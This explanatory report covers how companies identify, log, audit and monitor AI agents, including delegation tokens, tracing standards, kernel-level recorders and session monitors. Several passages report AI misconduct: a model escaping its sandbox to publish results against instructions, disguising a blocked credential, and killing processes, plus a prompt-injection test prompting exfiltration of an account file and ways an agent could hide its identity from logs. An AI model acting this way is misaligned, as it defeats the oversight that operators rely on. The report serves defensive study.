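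2. The helper looks for the variables. If it finds one, it knows which agent started the command and in which session.
3. The helper proves to the company's identity server that it is a genuine copy. Steele relies on App Attest, a feature introduced with macOS 27 that lets a server verify that a message came from an unmodified copy of an application.
4. The server issues a token that identifies the engineer and includes claims about the agent and its session.
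5. AWS accepts the token, and CloudTrail records the claims with the request.

Steele's sample log entry gives the user as `aidan` and the agent as `amp`, followed by an identifier for the conversation and the laptop's serial number. Another field, `agent_evidence`, has the value `env`, which shows that the agent was identified from an environment variable. If an agent deletes a storage folder, the company can use the CloudTrail entry to find the conversation in which it did so. The company can also use the claims in its access rules, for example to let an engineer open certain files but refuse the same request from that engineer's agent.

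If a coding agent starts several sub-agents and they all inherit its session variable, their requests will have the same identifier in CloudTrail.

Steele also tries to stop an agent from reusing credentials from an earlier command. The helper encrypts stored credentials with a key in the Mac's protected hardware, and the encryption depends partly on whether the helper detected an agent. But he calls the detection best-effort. A malicious agent could remove the variables before starting the AWS command and detach the command from its own process, and the log would attribute the action to the engineer. App Attest would not reveal this, because it only proves that the genuine helper reported what it found.

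An agent's own report of its identity is therefore good evidence only when the software is honest. Steele argues that coding agents are generally not malicious and do not try to hide. For an accidental deletion, the reported session is probably the right one. But a missing session identifier does not prove that a person typed the command, and another program could have copied an identifier that is present. Steele says his tool is meant to improve operations rather than lock anything down. The code is only a demonstration, which an AI wrote and he did not review closely.

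### Altered, forged and borrowed identifiers

Chan and colleagues distinguish three attacks on instance identifiers. Each needs a different defence:

| Attack | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Someone changes `cleaner:04` to `cleaner:05` while the request is travelling to the database | An encrypted connection such as TLS |
| Forged identifier | An attacker invents an identifier and claims that the company issued it | The issuer's digital signature |
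| Borrowed identifier | `cleaner:05` sends a request with the genuine identifier of `cleaner:04` | A link between the identifier and one instance or its output |

A digital signature works against forgery because only the issuer has the private key needed to create it, while anyone with the matching public key can check it. A signature also reveals changes to the signed text, so it gives some protection against tampering even without TLS. But it doesn't prevent borrowing, because an exact copy of a signed identifier still has a valid signature.

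Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it without further proof. The example that Jones and colleagues work through ends with a token of this kind, called a bearer token. It expires after one minute, which limits the damage from theft but does not show who used it during that minute. A stronger token includes a reference to a cryptographic key, and the sender must prove that it has the matching private key. If `cleaner:05` copied such a token from `cleaner:04` but could not use `cleaner:04`'s key, the database would reject its request. Chan and colleagues suggest a related defence for text and images, binding the identifier to a particular output so that nobody can attach it to another one.

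Attestation helps at an earlier stage, by preventing an agent from requesting a credential under another agent's name, provided the platform can distinguish the two. It would not protect `cleaner:04` from `cleaner:05` if both ran in the same process and could read the same key. A company that wants proof of which instance acted therefore has to separate the instances on the machine as well as in the log.

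Even if an identifier is perfectly protected, its issuer may not be trustworthy. Chan and colleagues set this problem aside. They also distinguish an identifier's security from its accuracy, since a company can sign an identifier that contains a mistake. Oswal and Cadeddu note that an agent can keep its valid identity after an attacker has replaced one of the software components it depends on. Credential checks will also succeed if a malicious web page causes `cleaner:04` to delete a table, because that agent did send the command.

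### Standards for agent identity

The basic standards for tokens and workload identities predate the current generation of agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, reviews how far these standards apply to agents. It considers existing methods adequate for simpler cases, such as an agent that uses tools within one company, but less suited to agents that pass tasks to other agents across company boundaries. It favours explicit delegation over impersonation.

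In February 2026, the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a part of NIST that builds example solutions with companies, published a concept paper on software and AI agent identity and asked for comments. The paper is an early step that proposes a project and sets no requirements.

The IETF drafts deal with more specific gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to represent the parties in a delegation across several kinds of token, along with labels for the type of actor. This would help with the confusion between `sub` and `onBehalfOf`, but only if other developers adopted it. Prasad and colleagues focus on preserving the delegation chain and define six profiles, including ones in which a service receives the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. A company might reveal less to keep outsiders from learning how its internal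 systems work, but an outside investigator would then have fewer names to follow.

These drafts are proposals by individuals and are still changing. Prasad and colleagues addressed theirs to an IETF group called SPICE in April 2026, but by June they had moved it to the OAuth group. The June version expires on 17 December unless they renew it. Flanagan expects that deciding when to use these mechanisms, and what information to send through them, will be at least as hard as developing them.

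Vendors are moving faster than the standards, so each cloud may end up with its own incompatible agent identities. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, makes this point in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026). She says that AWS can give an agent its own identity and record what it does, but large companies also run agents on other clouds and platforms. She adds that the industry has not fully solved how to manage them all together.

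### Revoking one agent's credential and the cost at scale

With separate credentials, the company could disable only the agent that deleted the table. If the database checks a central list on every request, the company can block that agent's next command. But if the database accepts any signed token until the token expires, the company can only refuse to issue another one. An agent with a five-minute token that sends one command a second could send up to 300 more commands.

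Oswal and Cadeddu combine both methods. In their design, credentials expire within minutes, and a kill switch takes effect at the agent's next action because the system checks the switch before authorising anything. This check has to be fast because it delays every request.

Delegation makes revocation harder. Under RFC 8693, exchanging one token for another does not create a close link between them. If the company revokes the token of `cleaner:04`, the token that `archiver:07` obtained with it may keep working. The standard leaves it to each system to pass revocations along. To stop an agent and all those below it in the delegation chain, the company needs either a record of which tokens came from which, or tokens that expire soon enough that it can wait.

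Credentials that expire sooner must be replaced more often. An agent that runs all day with five-minute credentials needs 288 of them, so 1,000 such agents need 288,000 a day. One-hour credentials would reduce this to 24,000 but could leave a revoked agent active for up to an hour. Issuing 288,000 a day takes about three requests a second, which seems manageable for an automated system. Browsers and websites already depend on this kind of automation at large scale. Chan and colleagues mention Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates automatically, as a possible model for people who run agents themselves.

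The objection that separate credentials are too burdensome is stronger for the supporting systems than for the tokens themselves. Oswal and Cadeddu's design requires a sidecar, a small helper program, next to each workload. Every request must also wait for an authorisation check, and if the check fails, the system blocks the agents' actions. The paper does not measure this overhead in a large deployment. Someone also has to decide what each agent may do. ITPro notes that in a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in accounts and other identities for software. Individual permissions for thousands of agents that exist for a few minutes each would be unmanageable if a person had to approve every one.

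Companies can avoid much of that work by setting permissions for each type of agent and giving a separate name to each running copy. An administrator can review the permissions for all data cleaners once, however many are running, while the platform automatically gives each copy its own name and key. The company can then revoke access for one copy or for the whole type. This is close to McGuinness's argument for identifying the software and the running copy in different fields. The agents still depend on the system that issues their keys, so a company would still have to plan for what they should do when that system is down.

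## Recording each agent's actions and linking the records

If each agent has its own credentials, the database host's log can show that `archiver:07` deleted the orders table, but not which instructions or model reply led to the deletion. Other systems may hold that information, and an investigator has to connect their records to the host's log entry.

A company can record an agent's actions in four places:

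| Recording point | What it captures | Finest unit it can usually separate | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Prompts, model calls, tool calls and handoffs | One step of one instance | What a tool does after it starts |
| A gateway in front of the tools | Requests, their parameters and whether the gateway allowed them | One request, under the name in its credential | Actions that bypass the gateway |
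| The operating system | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | One process (a running program) | Which agent was responsible, if several share a process |
| The service acted on | The request that arrived and its effect | One request, under the name in its credential | The prompt, and the agent's steps elsewhere |

### Traces from the agent's own software

Most agents run on a framework, a software library that builds the prompts, calls the model and carries out the tool calls the model requests. The framework handles the instruction, the reply and the tool's result, so it can record all of them together. It usually records them in a trace made up of spans, each of which describes one step. A span has its own identifier, the identifier of the step that started it, and a trace identifier that all steps of the same request share.

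A trace of Alice's request to tidy up the database might look like this:

```
trace 7f3a
  a1  invoke_agent planner:01
    a2  chat
    a3  invoke_agent cleaner:04
      a4  chat
      a5  invoke_agent archiver:07
        a6  chat
        a7  execute_tool delete_table
```

An investigator can start from `a7` and follow the parent identifiers back to the archiver, the cleaner and the planner. The labels come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* uses a span such as `chat` to represent a call in which the model answers or requests a tool call. Here, `a6` records the model's request for the deletion, and `a7` records the framework's call to the tool.

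OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation it is working in. The only fields they always require are the type of operation and the model's provider. They require the agent's identifier only "if applicable", so software can follow the conventions and still produce traces that don't identify the agent. Several runs can also share one identifier. OpenTelemetry's example value has the format of an OpenAI assistant's identifier, which a developer creates once and every run of that assistant would share. An investigator would have to tell the runs apart by their span or conversation identifiers.

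Recording the text of prompts and messages is opt-in, so by default a trace may show that the archiver called `delete_table` but not the instructions that led it to do so.

OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions as "Development", so the field names can change. A company that searches a year of traces may have to look for the same information under several names. OpenTelemetry has moved the conventions to a separate repository, according to its *Moved* notice. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, wrote in August 2026 that the new repository was also still in development, and advised companies to adopt the conventions but track versions. The conventions have no overhead figure, because overhead depends on the software that implements them and on how much text it stores.

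Even a complete trace covers only what the framework handles. If a tool runs a script, the trace may contain a single span for it, whatever the script does. Wong and Chen (2026) add in *ExecWeave* that a recorded shell command does not prove that the corresponding program ran.

### Gateways and services

A gateway receives an agent's requests and forwards them to the tools. Ordinary gateways decide whether a caller may reach a service, such as the payments system. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that for agents the important question is usually which parameters to allow, such as how much money the agent may send and to whom. Investigators also need these details for attribution, to match an entry in the gateway's log to one at the service.

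Agents can also flood a log, because they may keep retrying after an error that would usually make a person stop. For actions that nobody has defined yet, Oswal and Cadeddu's system therefore keeps one row per organisation and type of action and updates it at each attempt. This prevents an agent stuck in a loop from filling the table, but investigators cannot use the table to tell individual attempts apart. The system stores the names of the parameters but not their values, because nobody has decided which values are safe to keep.

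The system also keeps old versions of each action's definition and links every record to the version in force at the time. Without this, an investigator in June might read a March record of "archive table" as a harmless copy, when the action then also deleted the original.

An agent bypasses the gateway when it runs a command on its own server or connects directly to the database with a stored password. A gateway's overhead is mainly the delay from its authorisation check, but Oswal and Cadeddu give no figure for this delay.

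The service's own log is the best evidence that the deletion happened, because the host records the command it executed and does not rely on the agent's report. The log can distinguish agents only if they use different credentials. Most database hosts already keep some log of requests, so the extra logging probably means adding a few fields to each entry. The company cannot make this decision on its own, because another organisation runs the service.

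### Recording in the operating system

An agent needs the operating system to start a program, change a file or open a network connection. A recorder at the operating-system level can therefore capture what a script does even if the agent framework logged only the script's name. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built such a recorder with eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

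AgentSight captures the agent's exchanges with the model at the encryption library, where the text is still readable. From the kernel it collects events such as program starts, file openings and network connections. It then joins the two streams with three kinds of evidence:

- **Process tree:** The kernel reports which process started which, so AgentSight can trace a script's actions back to the agent that launched it.
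- **Time:** AgentSight looks for system events in a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model reply.
- **Arguments:** If a file name, web address or command appears in the reply and then in a system event, the two probably belong together.

In one test of AgentSight, a coding agent had to download and build a program. The program's instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent read the server's account file and send it to an outside address as if this were part of the build. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37 and linked the web page visit to the outgoing transfer. A second model then flagged the sequence as inconsistent with the agent's task. A framework's log might have contained only a successful script call.

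Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead by running three programming tasks with Claude Code, three times each with and without AgentSight. The tasks took 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% longer with AgentSight, or 2.9% on average. With so few runs, the smallest difference (0.32 seconds in a 92-second task) could easily be due to chance, but the overhead does seem low.

ExecWeave, Wong and Chen's own recorder, slowed programs down far more. They ran three fixed workloads of file operations and short programs on Linux, and the median increase in running time ranged from 62.3% to 408.8%. At the upper figure, a ten-second job would take about 51 seconds. The version they measured takes repeated snapshots of running processes and connections, whereas AgentSight filters events inside the kernel and passes on only those from the agent and the programs it started. The workloads also differed. A coding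 agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so a recorder slows it down less than it would a test that consists entirely of file operations.

Snapshots can also miss short events. If a recorder checks every 500 milliseconds, a command that runs for 50 milliseconds at a random moment falls between checks about nine times in ten. An eBPF recorder avoids this because the kernel notifies it when a program starts. But it has to run on the same machine as the agent and cannot record what happens inside a remote service. When the archiver deleted the orders table, an eBPF recorder could have captured the archiver's connection to the database host but not what the host did with the command.

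### Two agents that start a command at the same moment

Suppose `cleaner:04` and `cleaner:05` run on one server. At 02:14:07, each receives a model reply with an instruction to run `python tidy.py`, and both commands start within a few milliseconds of each other. One of the commands deletes a folder of backups.

A log of file changes may show only when the folder disappeared. ExecWeave's file-system notifications, for example, do not identify the process that made a change. A recorder that links file operations to processes can supply this information, and here it shows that process 4102 deleted the folder. If each agent runs in its own process, the process tree then identifies the agent:

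```
3001  cleaner:04
  4101  python tidy.py
3002  cleaner:05
  4102  python tidy.py   (deletes the folder)
```

Process 3002, which is `cleaner:05`, started process 4102. The investigator still needs a record that links 3002 to that agent. The program that launched the agents may have saved one, or AgentSight's copy of the model traffic from process 3002 may contain the agent's instructions.

Now suppose both agents are sub-agents running inside their parent's process, number 3000. Both commands have the same parent process, start time and arguments, so none of AgentSight's three kinds of evidence can tell them apart. If the model had told one agent to run `tidy.py --year 2023` and the other to run `tidy.py --year 2026`, the arguments would have been enough to distinguish them.

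Zheng and colleagues describe their combined signals as definitive evidence of what caused what, but their evaluation consists of the overhead measurements and three case studies, and does not report how often AgentSight links an action to the wrong model call. Wong and Chen are more cautious. ExecWeave searches for processes that match a recorded command within three seconds at most, and creates a link only if it finds exactly one. In this case it finds two, so it creates no link. Wong and Chen argue that, for accountability, a wrong attribution can do more damage than an explicit unknown.

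This rule can still fail if the recorder misses a process. If process 4101 finished between two snapshots, process 4102 would be the only candidate for both agents' commands. ExecWeave could then link it to both commands, and one of those links would be wrong. To test this kind of failure, Wong and Chen removed the true process from artificial data, left one similar process, and confirmed that this can produce a false match. ExecWeave therefore marks all such links as inferred, not as proof of cause.

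The reliable solution is to record the connection when the command starts. The operating system gives every new process a number, and the framework can save that number in the span for the tool call. It could also pass the span identifier to the command in an environment variable, as Steele's coding agents do with their session identifiers. An investigator could then trace the deleted folder to process 4102, then to the tool call, and then to the model reply that triggered it.

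| Record | Agents in separate processes | Agents in one process |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the command | Cannot separate them | Cannot separate them |
| Parent process | Separates them | Cannot separate them |
| Command arguments | Separate them if the commands differ | Separate them if the commands differ |
| Trace identifier, saved with the process number | Separates them if they work on different requests | Separates them if they work on different requests |
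| Span identifier, saved with the process number | Separates them | Separates them |

The trace identifier is often too broad to identify a single agent because sub-agents working on the same request share it. Adding the span identifier takes little effort, but the framework's developers have to build it in before anything goes wrong.

### What existing tools cover

Few tools combine the recording points in this way. In a review, Wang and colleagues found that most logging methods are built into the agent's framework or workflow. A smaller group records at gateways or system boundaries, and only a few methods do both. Similarly, of the nine agent-monitoring systems that Wong and Chen compared with ExecWeave, only AgentSight is documented as doing its own independent recording of the operating system. Some of the others can include such data, but developers have to add it themselves.

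Wang and colleagues also found that the methods commonly record inputs, outputs and timings, but less often record permissions or the agent's stated reasons. A company could have a detailed record of the archiver's deletion, including how long it took, without knowing whether the archiver had permission. Some tools try to fill such gaps afterwards. Watson, a system in the review, uses a model to reconstruct an agent's possible reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The result may help a developer find a bug, but it is an inference rather than a record of what the agent did.

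The most mature open-source tools are those for logging itself, such as MLflow, Langfuse and Arize Phoenix. Tools that organise the logs for later analysis do not yet share a common format. Even a shared format might not be enough, because two frameworks can use the same field for different things. If one framework records a "handoff" when an agent sends a task and another records it when the recipient accepts the task, a combined log could show events in the wrong order.

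Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers remove one type of record at a time and check which questions they can still answer. This test seems more useful than counting fields, because the process number in the two-agent example matters more than several pages of additional model output. They do not conclude that companies should record everything.

### An architecture for audit records

Developers mostly use traces to fix faults in their own systems. An auditor also needs to know who authorised an action and whether that permission was still valid. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes OpenTelemetry's conventions, which standardise how software transmits telemetry, from audit trails, which contain identities, permissions and delegation chains. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, adds that ordinary traces do not fully represent things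 such as memory items, retrieved passages and messages between agents.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to link such records across companies. Kühlewind and Birkholz, who work at the telecoms company Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, published the current version as an Internet-Draft on 7 September. In one example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To ask for a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

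The draft defines four types of record, and its overview adds a fifth for the services that agents use:

| Record | What it contains | Possible record for the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and conversations between agents | The request for a cheap flight, and the messages between the three agents |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with what limits | The user's agent authorises the agency's agent to buy one ticket |
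| Authorisation transition | A change in permissions | The user approves a payment |
| Action | An operation at the point where it took effect | An agent orders the ticket |
| Service | The outcome at an external service | The airline's system issues a business-class ticket |

If the user's agent asked the agency for the cheapest fare and the agency's agent then asked the airline for business class, the interaction records would show that the agency's agent changed the request. A delegation record alone might not reveal this, because the agency's agent could have had permission to buy either ticket.

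Each participant writes its own records, so linking them requires common identifiers. Kühlewind and Birkholz call this shared information the audit context. It includes a trace identifier, the identifier of the preceding event, the current actor and the person or organisation for whom it acts. An agent would pass this context with its requests, in HTTP headers or inside an access token. Web standards can already carry a trace identifier from one company to another, but they would need extensions for identity, delegation and permissions.

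In a simplified version of the draft's format, the action record for the deleted table might be:

```
{
  "event_id": "act-456",
  "trace_id": "7f3a",
  "parent_id": "int-031",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T03:02:11Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": "archiver:07",
  "on_behalf_of": "alice",
  "operation": "delete_table",
  "delegation_chain": ["alice", "planner:01", "cleaner:04", "archiver:07"]
}
```

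The `parent_id` refers to the interaction record that led to the deletion, here the cleaner's instruction to the archiver. With the authorisation transition records, an auditor could also work out what the archiver was allowed to do at 03:02. If Alice had withdrawn her permission at 03:01, the records would show that the archiver acted a minute after the withdrawal, perhaps with a token that had not expired yet.

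The draft is less clear about who writes the action record. Its overview assigns action records to the agent, but elsewhere it says they come from the boundary where a call takes effect, and that tools and services should record requests as they observe them. This matters to an investigator because a deletion record from the database host is independent evidence, unlike one from the archiver.

Kühlewind and Birkholz limit the architecture to checking actions after they happen. Participants may write the records while the agents are working, but using the records to block an action is outside the draft's scope. The company could use the records to establish how it lost the orders table, but would need a separate control to prevent the deletion.

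### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

Kühlewind and Birkholz also wanted the IETF to form a working group on the subject. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a "birds of a feather" session, a meeting where IETF participants discuss whether to start new work. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft supported the request. The proposed group would have defined a common data model for audit records and ways to pass the audit context between companies, largely by extending existing protocols such as OAuth.

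Kühlewind submitted the session request on 22 May 2026 and revised it twice in the following week. The IETF declined it on 6 July, and the request's public history does not include a reason. Declining a session is not a technical judgment on the architecture. The draft's current version appeared two months after that decision.

The subject came up again at IETF 127 in November, but the IETF does not appear to have decided to form a working group yet. The architecture was still an individual draft on 13 November, so it had no formal standing as IETF work. Its field names are placeholders, so companies that adopt them now might have to change their systems later.

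### Why an operator's own log does not settle a dispute

Suppose the company blames the database host for losing the orders table, and the host answers that `archiver:07` deleted it. The company produces a log in which the archiver only read the table. Even if the log is accurate, the host has little reason to trust it, because the company wrote and stored it and could have changed it. Oswal and Cadeddu consider ordinary logs adequate for debugging but not for disputes like this one.

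A common first step is to link the entries cryptographically. A hash function turns any text into a short value that changes completely if the text changes. If rᵢ is the i-th record and H is the hash function, the log stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

with each record. Since every value depends on the previous one, changing record 62 also changes the values for all later records. The operator then signs the values.

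But the company holds the signing key, so it could remove record 62, recalculate everything after it and sign the new version. Anyone who saw only the new log would find it consistent. The host could expose the change if it had saved the original value for record 80, because the new value would be different. If its last saved value was for record 50, it would not detect the change, because the values before record 62 would stay the same. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that in their own system, someone with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite past records. Earlier exports held by other people would reveal the rewrite but not prevent it.

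Oswal and Cadeddu let customers export the records and check them with an independent tool, so that customers don't have to rely on the vendor's answer. The export also has to state which period it covers and whether it is complete, because every record in it could be valid while others are missing. They think the system should mark an export as incomplete if it can't determine whether the export is complete. They admit that their system got this wrong at first.

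Records are harder to rewrite when they are stored separately from the agent. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, an independent auditing service stores and signs them. Keeping a list of hashes on the same machine as the records would not provide this protection, because someone who can change the records may also be able to change the list. Wong and Chen concede this limitation in ExecWeave. Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow agents to keep their own records and exchange them with the agents they deal with, which is simpler but requires more trust in the companies that run the agents.

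The company can go further by submitting a signed record, or only its hash if the content is confidential, to a transparency log, which is append-only and issues a receipt. The company then cannot credibly deny that the record existed in that form. The log's design also prevents its operator from showing one history to the company and another to the host. In case a log operator is compromised, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering records with several logs and checking that the logs agree.

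A receipt does not prove that the record was accurate. Remote attestation can add evidence about which software was running, and how it was configured, when the action took place. This evidence might reveal that the company had replaced its normal recorder with one that changed "delete" to "read", but it would not reveal an ordinary bug in the approved recorder.

### Events that nobody recorded

All of these methods protect records that already exist. If the company's recorder was switched off when the archiver deleted the table, the log could have valid signatures, an unbroken chain of hashes and receipts for every entry, and still omit the deletion. The company could also write a false record and register it immediately, and the transparency log would preserve it.

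Independent records offer some protection because investigators can compare them. If the host's log shows a deletion from `archiver:07` under trace `7f3a` and the company's log has no matching action, one of the logs is wrong or incomplete, or someone else may have used the archiver's credential. The mismatch does not settle which explanation is correct, but it gives investigators a specific deletion to examine.

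This works only if at least one honest participant recorded the event. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that their architecture does not solve the problem of a service refusing to record what happened, or of all the operators colluding. It also cannot help much with an agent that never registers, requests a credential or uses the gateway.

Oswal and Cadeddu propose looking for such agents by comparing several sources, including the company's code, its running programs and the credentials it has issued. An agent that appears in the code but never runs is not a concern, but a running program that holds a credential and appears nowhere in the code is much more suspicious. They have built this scanner as a separate library but have not yet added it to their running system. Even if they did, the scanner might find the program only after the deletion, when the company could disable the program's credential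 but not reconstruct what it had already done.

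## Monitoring agents while they run

An investigator can use good records to work out how the company lost the orders table, but saving the table would have required stopping `archiver:07` before the database host ran the agent's command. As agents run, a live monitor scores how likely their activity is to be a problem. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor blocks the activity, pauses the agent or alerts a person. The score can come from a fixed rule, a statistical test or a second language model that reads what the agent wrote and did.

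Some monitors check an action before it takes effect, which can stop an agent from deleting a database table but leaves only a moment for the check. Others read the agent's history afterwards, which allows a more careful judgment, but by then the agent may already have deleted the table. Companies must also decide whether monitors score single actions, whole sessions, accounts or groups of agents.

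### Single actions and whole sessions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that many safety controls for AI assistants score one action at a time. They block forbidden actions and ask the user to approve sensitive ones. A ban on deleting tables would have saved the orders table, but such controls work less well when whether a command is harmful depends on what came before. For example, deleting a table is routine after an agent has copied it to an archive, but not if the copy failed.

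OpenAI ran into this problem with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it instead followed the benchmark's own instructions to submit them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in, blocked access to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its results.

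Coding agents often submit code to GitHub, so a monitor that saw only the submission would have had little reason to flag it. The monitor also needed to see the instruction from the start of the session to recognise the problem. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it through. The model described what it was doing in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so anyone who read the whole session could have seen the purpose.

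OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads its whole trajectory (the sequence of actions so far). The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Users are well placed to judge because they know what they wanted the model to do, but they also want the task finished and may approve something that a security team would not.

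OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model's commands had stopped responding, and it tried to kill every process it was allowed to kill in its container. The command timed out. In a container shared by several agents, the same command might have ended the other agents' work too, so the rating seems to depend partly on luck. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

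### Accounts and groups of agents

A session monitor cannot detect a pattern that only appears across sessions. If forty sessions each copy a few hundred customer records, none may look unusual, but a monitor that adds up all the records copied under one account can flag the total. The account is also often the only unit a service provider can score. But when ten agents share an account, the normal work of nine can hide an unusual hour of activity by the tenth.

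A group monitor combines the records of agents that work on the same task or share something, such as a folder. For example, one sub-agent might be told to save a summary of a salary file in a shared folder, and another to send everything in that folder to an outside contractor. Both follow their instructions, but together they leak the salaries. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents, and that these failures may be beyond any single organisation's controls when the agents belong to different organisations.

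| What the monitor scores | What it catches best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | A command that breaks a clear rule | Steps that are harmful only in combination |
| Session | An agent working around an instruction or a block | Patterns across sessions, and harm done before the review |
| Account | Large totals across many sessions | A change in one of several agents that share the account |
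| Group of linked agents | A task divided among sub-agents, or harm from their interaction | Agents with no recorded link, and a change in only one member |

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor scores every action and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. This sounds low, but an agent may take 500 actions in a session. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless session is

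1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. To reduce this to 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one action in 50,000. In practice, errors are not independent. If a harmless command triggers the monitor once, it will probably do so again when the agent repeats it. The false alarms would then be concentrated in fewer sessions, but the average would still be one for every two sessions.

Scoring each session once avoids this accumulation, but most alerts can still be wrong if harmful sessions are rare. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor detects 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Only about 0.9% of the 10,094 alerts would be correct, so a reviewer would see about 105 false alarms for every harmful session.

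The company could raise the threshold, but it would miss more harmful sessions. It could also add a slower, more careful check of the flagged sessions. If this second check also keeps 95% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the harmless ones, about 90 harmful sessions and 100 harmless ones remain. Nearly half of the remaining alerts are then correct, but the company misses ten harmful sessions instead of five. This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. If both checks flag the same harmless clean-up script as an attack, the second check helps much less.

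### Small changes spread over many sub-agents

Some problems show up only as a small change in an agent's average behaviour. Suppose a data cleaner normally reads 100 rows of a table per query, with a standard deviation of 50. It then starts to collect customer details that it does not need, and its average rises to 110. The shift is only 0.2 standard deviations, so no single query stands out. The number of queries a monitor needs to detect the shift is

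n = ((z₁ + z₂) / d)²

where d is the shift in standard deviations. For a one-sided test (one that looks only for an increase), z₁ = 3.09 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and z₂ = 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting the shift. The monitor therefore needs (4.37 / 0.2)², or about 477 queries, if they are independent.

Now suppose the cleaner divides the same work among ten sub-agents, each of which makes 48 queries. A monitor that tests each sub-agent separately has only about a 4% chance of detecting the shift in a given one, so it will most likely miss the shift in all ten. If the monitor pools the 480 queries, its chance of detecting the shift is 90% again. Pooling also produces fewer false alarms, because the monitor runs one test instead of ten.

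Pooling makes a change harder to detect when it affects only one agent. If ten independent agents make 477 queries each and one of them shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, the average for the whole group shifts by only 0.02. The pooled test then has about a 4% chance of detecting the change, while a separate test of that agent has a 90% chance. A company that doesn't know which situation it will face needs both tests. It also needs a record of which agent started which, so that it knows which queries to pool.

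In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the results. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI tracks the overall rate of misalignment flags, which mark possible unwanted behaviour, across training steps to spot new problems and regressions. A rising rate can show that the model is changing even if no single flag is serious.

### Comparing an agent with its own past

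The data cleaner's usual 100 rows per query is its baseline, the level of activity that the monitor treats as normal. Each agent should have a separate baseline because normal activity for a data cleaner would be alarming for an agent that answers customers' emails. The calculation above assumed that the baseline was known exactly. If the monitor has to estimate it from an equal number of earlier queries, it needs about 955 queries before the change and 955 after it.

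A new agent does not have that much history. With only 20 earlier queries, the monitor could reliably detect only shifts of about one standard deviation (50 rows per query) or more, however long it ran afterwards. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that an instance may exist for a single task, in which case there is no earlier behavior to compare against.

The usual substitute is a baseline for the agent type, such as all data cleaners. The monitor can gradually replace it with the instance's own history:

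baseline = w × (instance average) + (1 − w) × (type average), with w = m / (m + k)

Here, m is the number of queries the instance has made, and k is the variance among one instance's queries divided by the variance among the instances' averages. If those averages have a standard deviation of 10 rows, k is 50² / 10² = 25. A new instance starts with the type's baseline, and after 25 queries its own history counts for half.

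This is a compromise, because a cleaner with an unusually large customer would look suspicious at first, and one that misbehaved from its first query would gradually make its misbehaviour part of the baseline. A company also has to recalculate baselines when it changes the model, the tools or the instructions. Baselines therefore suit agents that do the same work every day. For a general assistant, it makes more sense to compare its actions with the user's request, as OpenAI's trajectory monitor does. This also works for a new instance.

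### Using several levels together

OpenAI published a description of its expanded internal monitoring on 29 October 2026. The system has four layers, and the later ones use more computing power on fewer cases. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an article on a Spanish-language technology news site, describes them as follows:

1. Activation probes, small classifiers that examine the model's internal activity, look for worrying patterns. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts that many alarms will be false.
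2. A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's full history and run code in a closed environment.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other data before deciding whether to alert a person.

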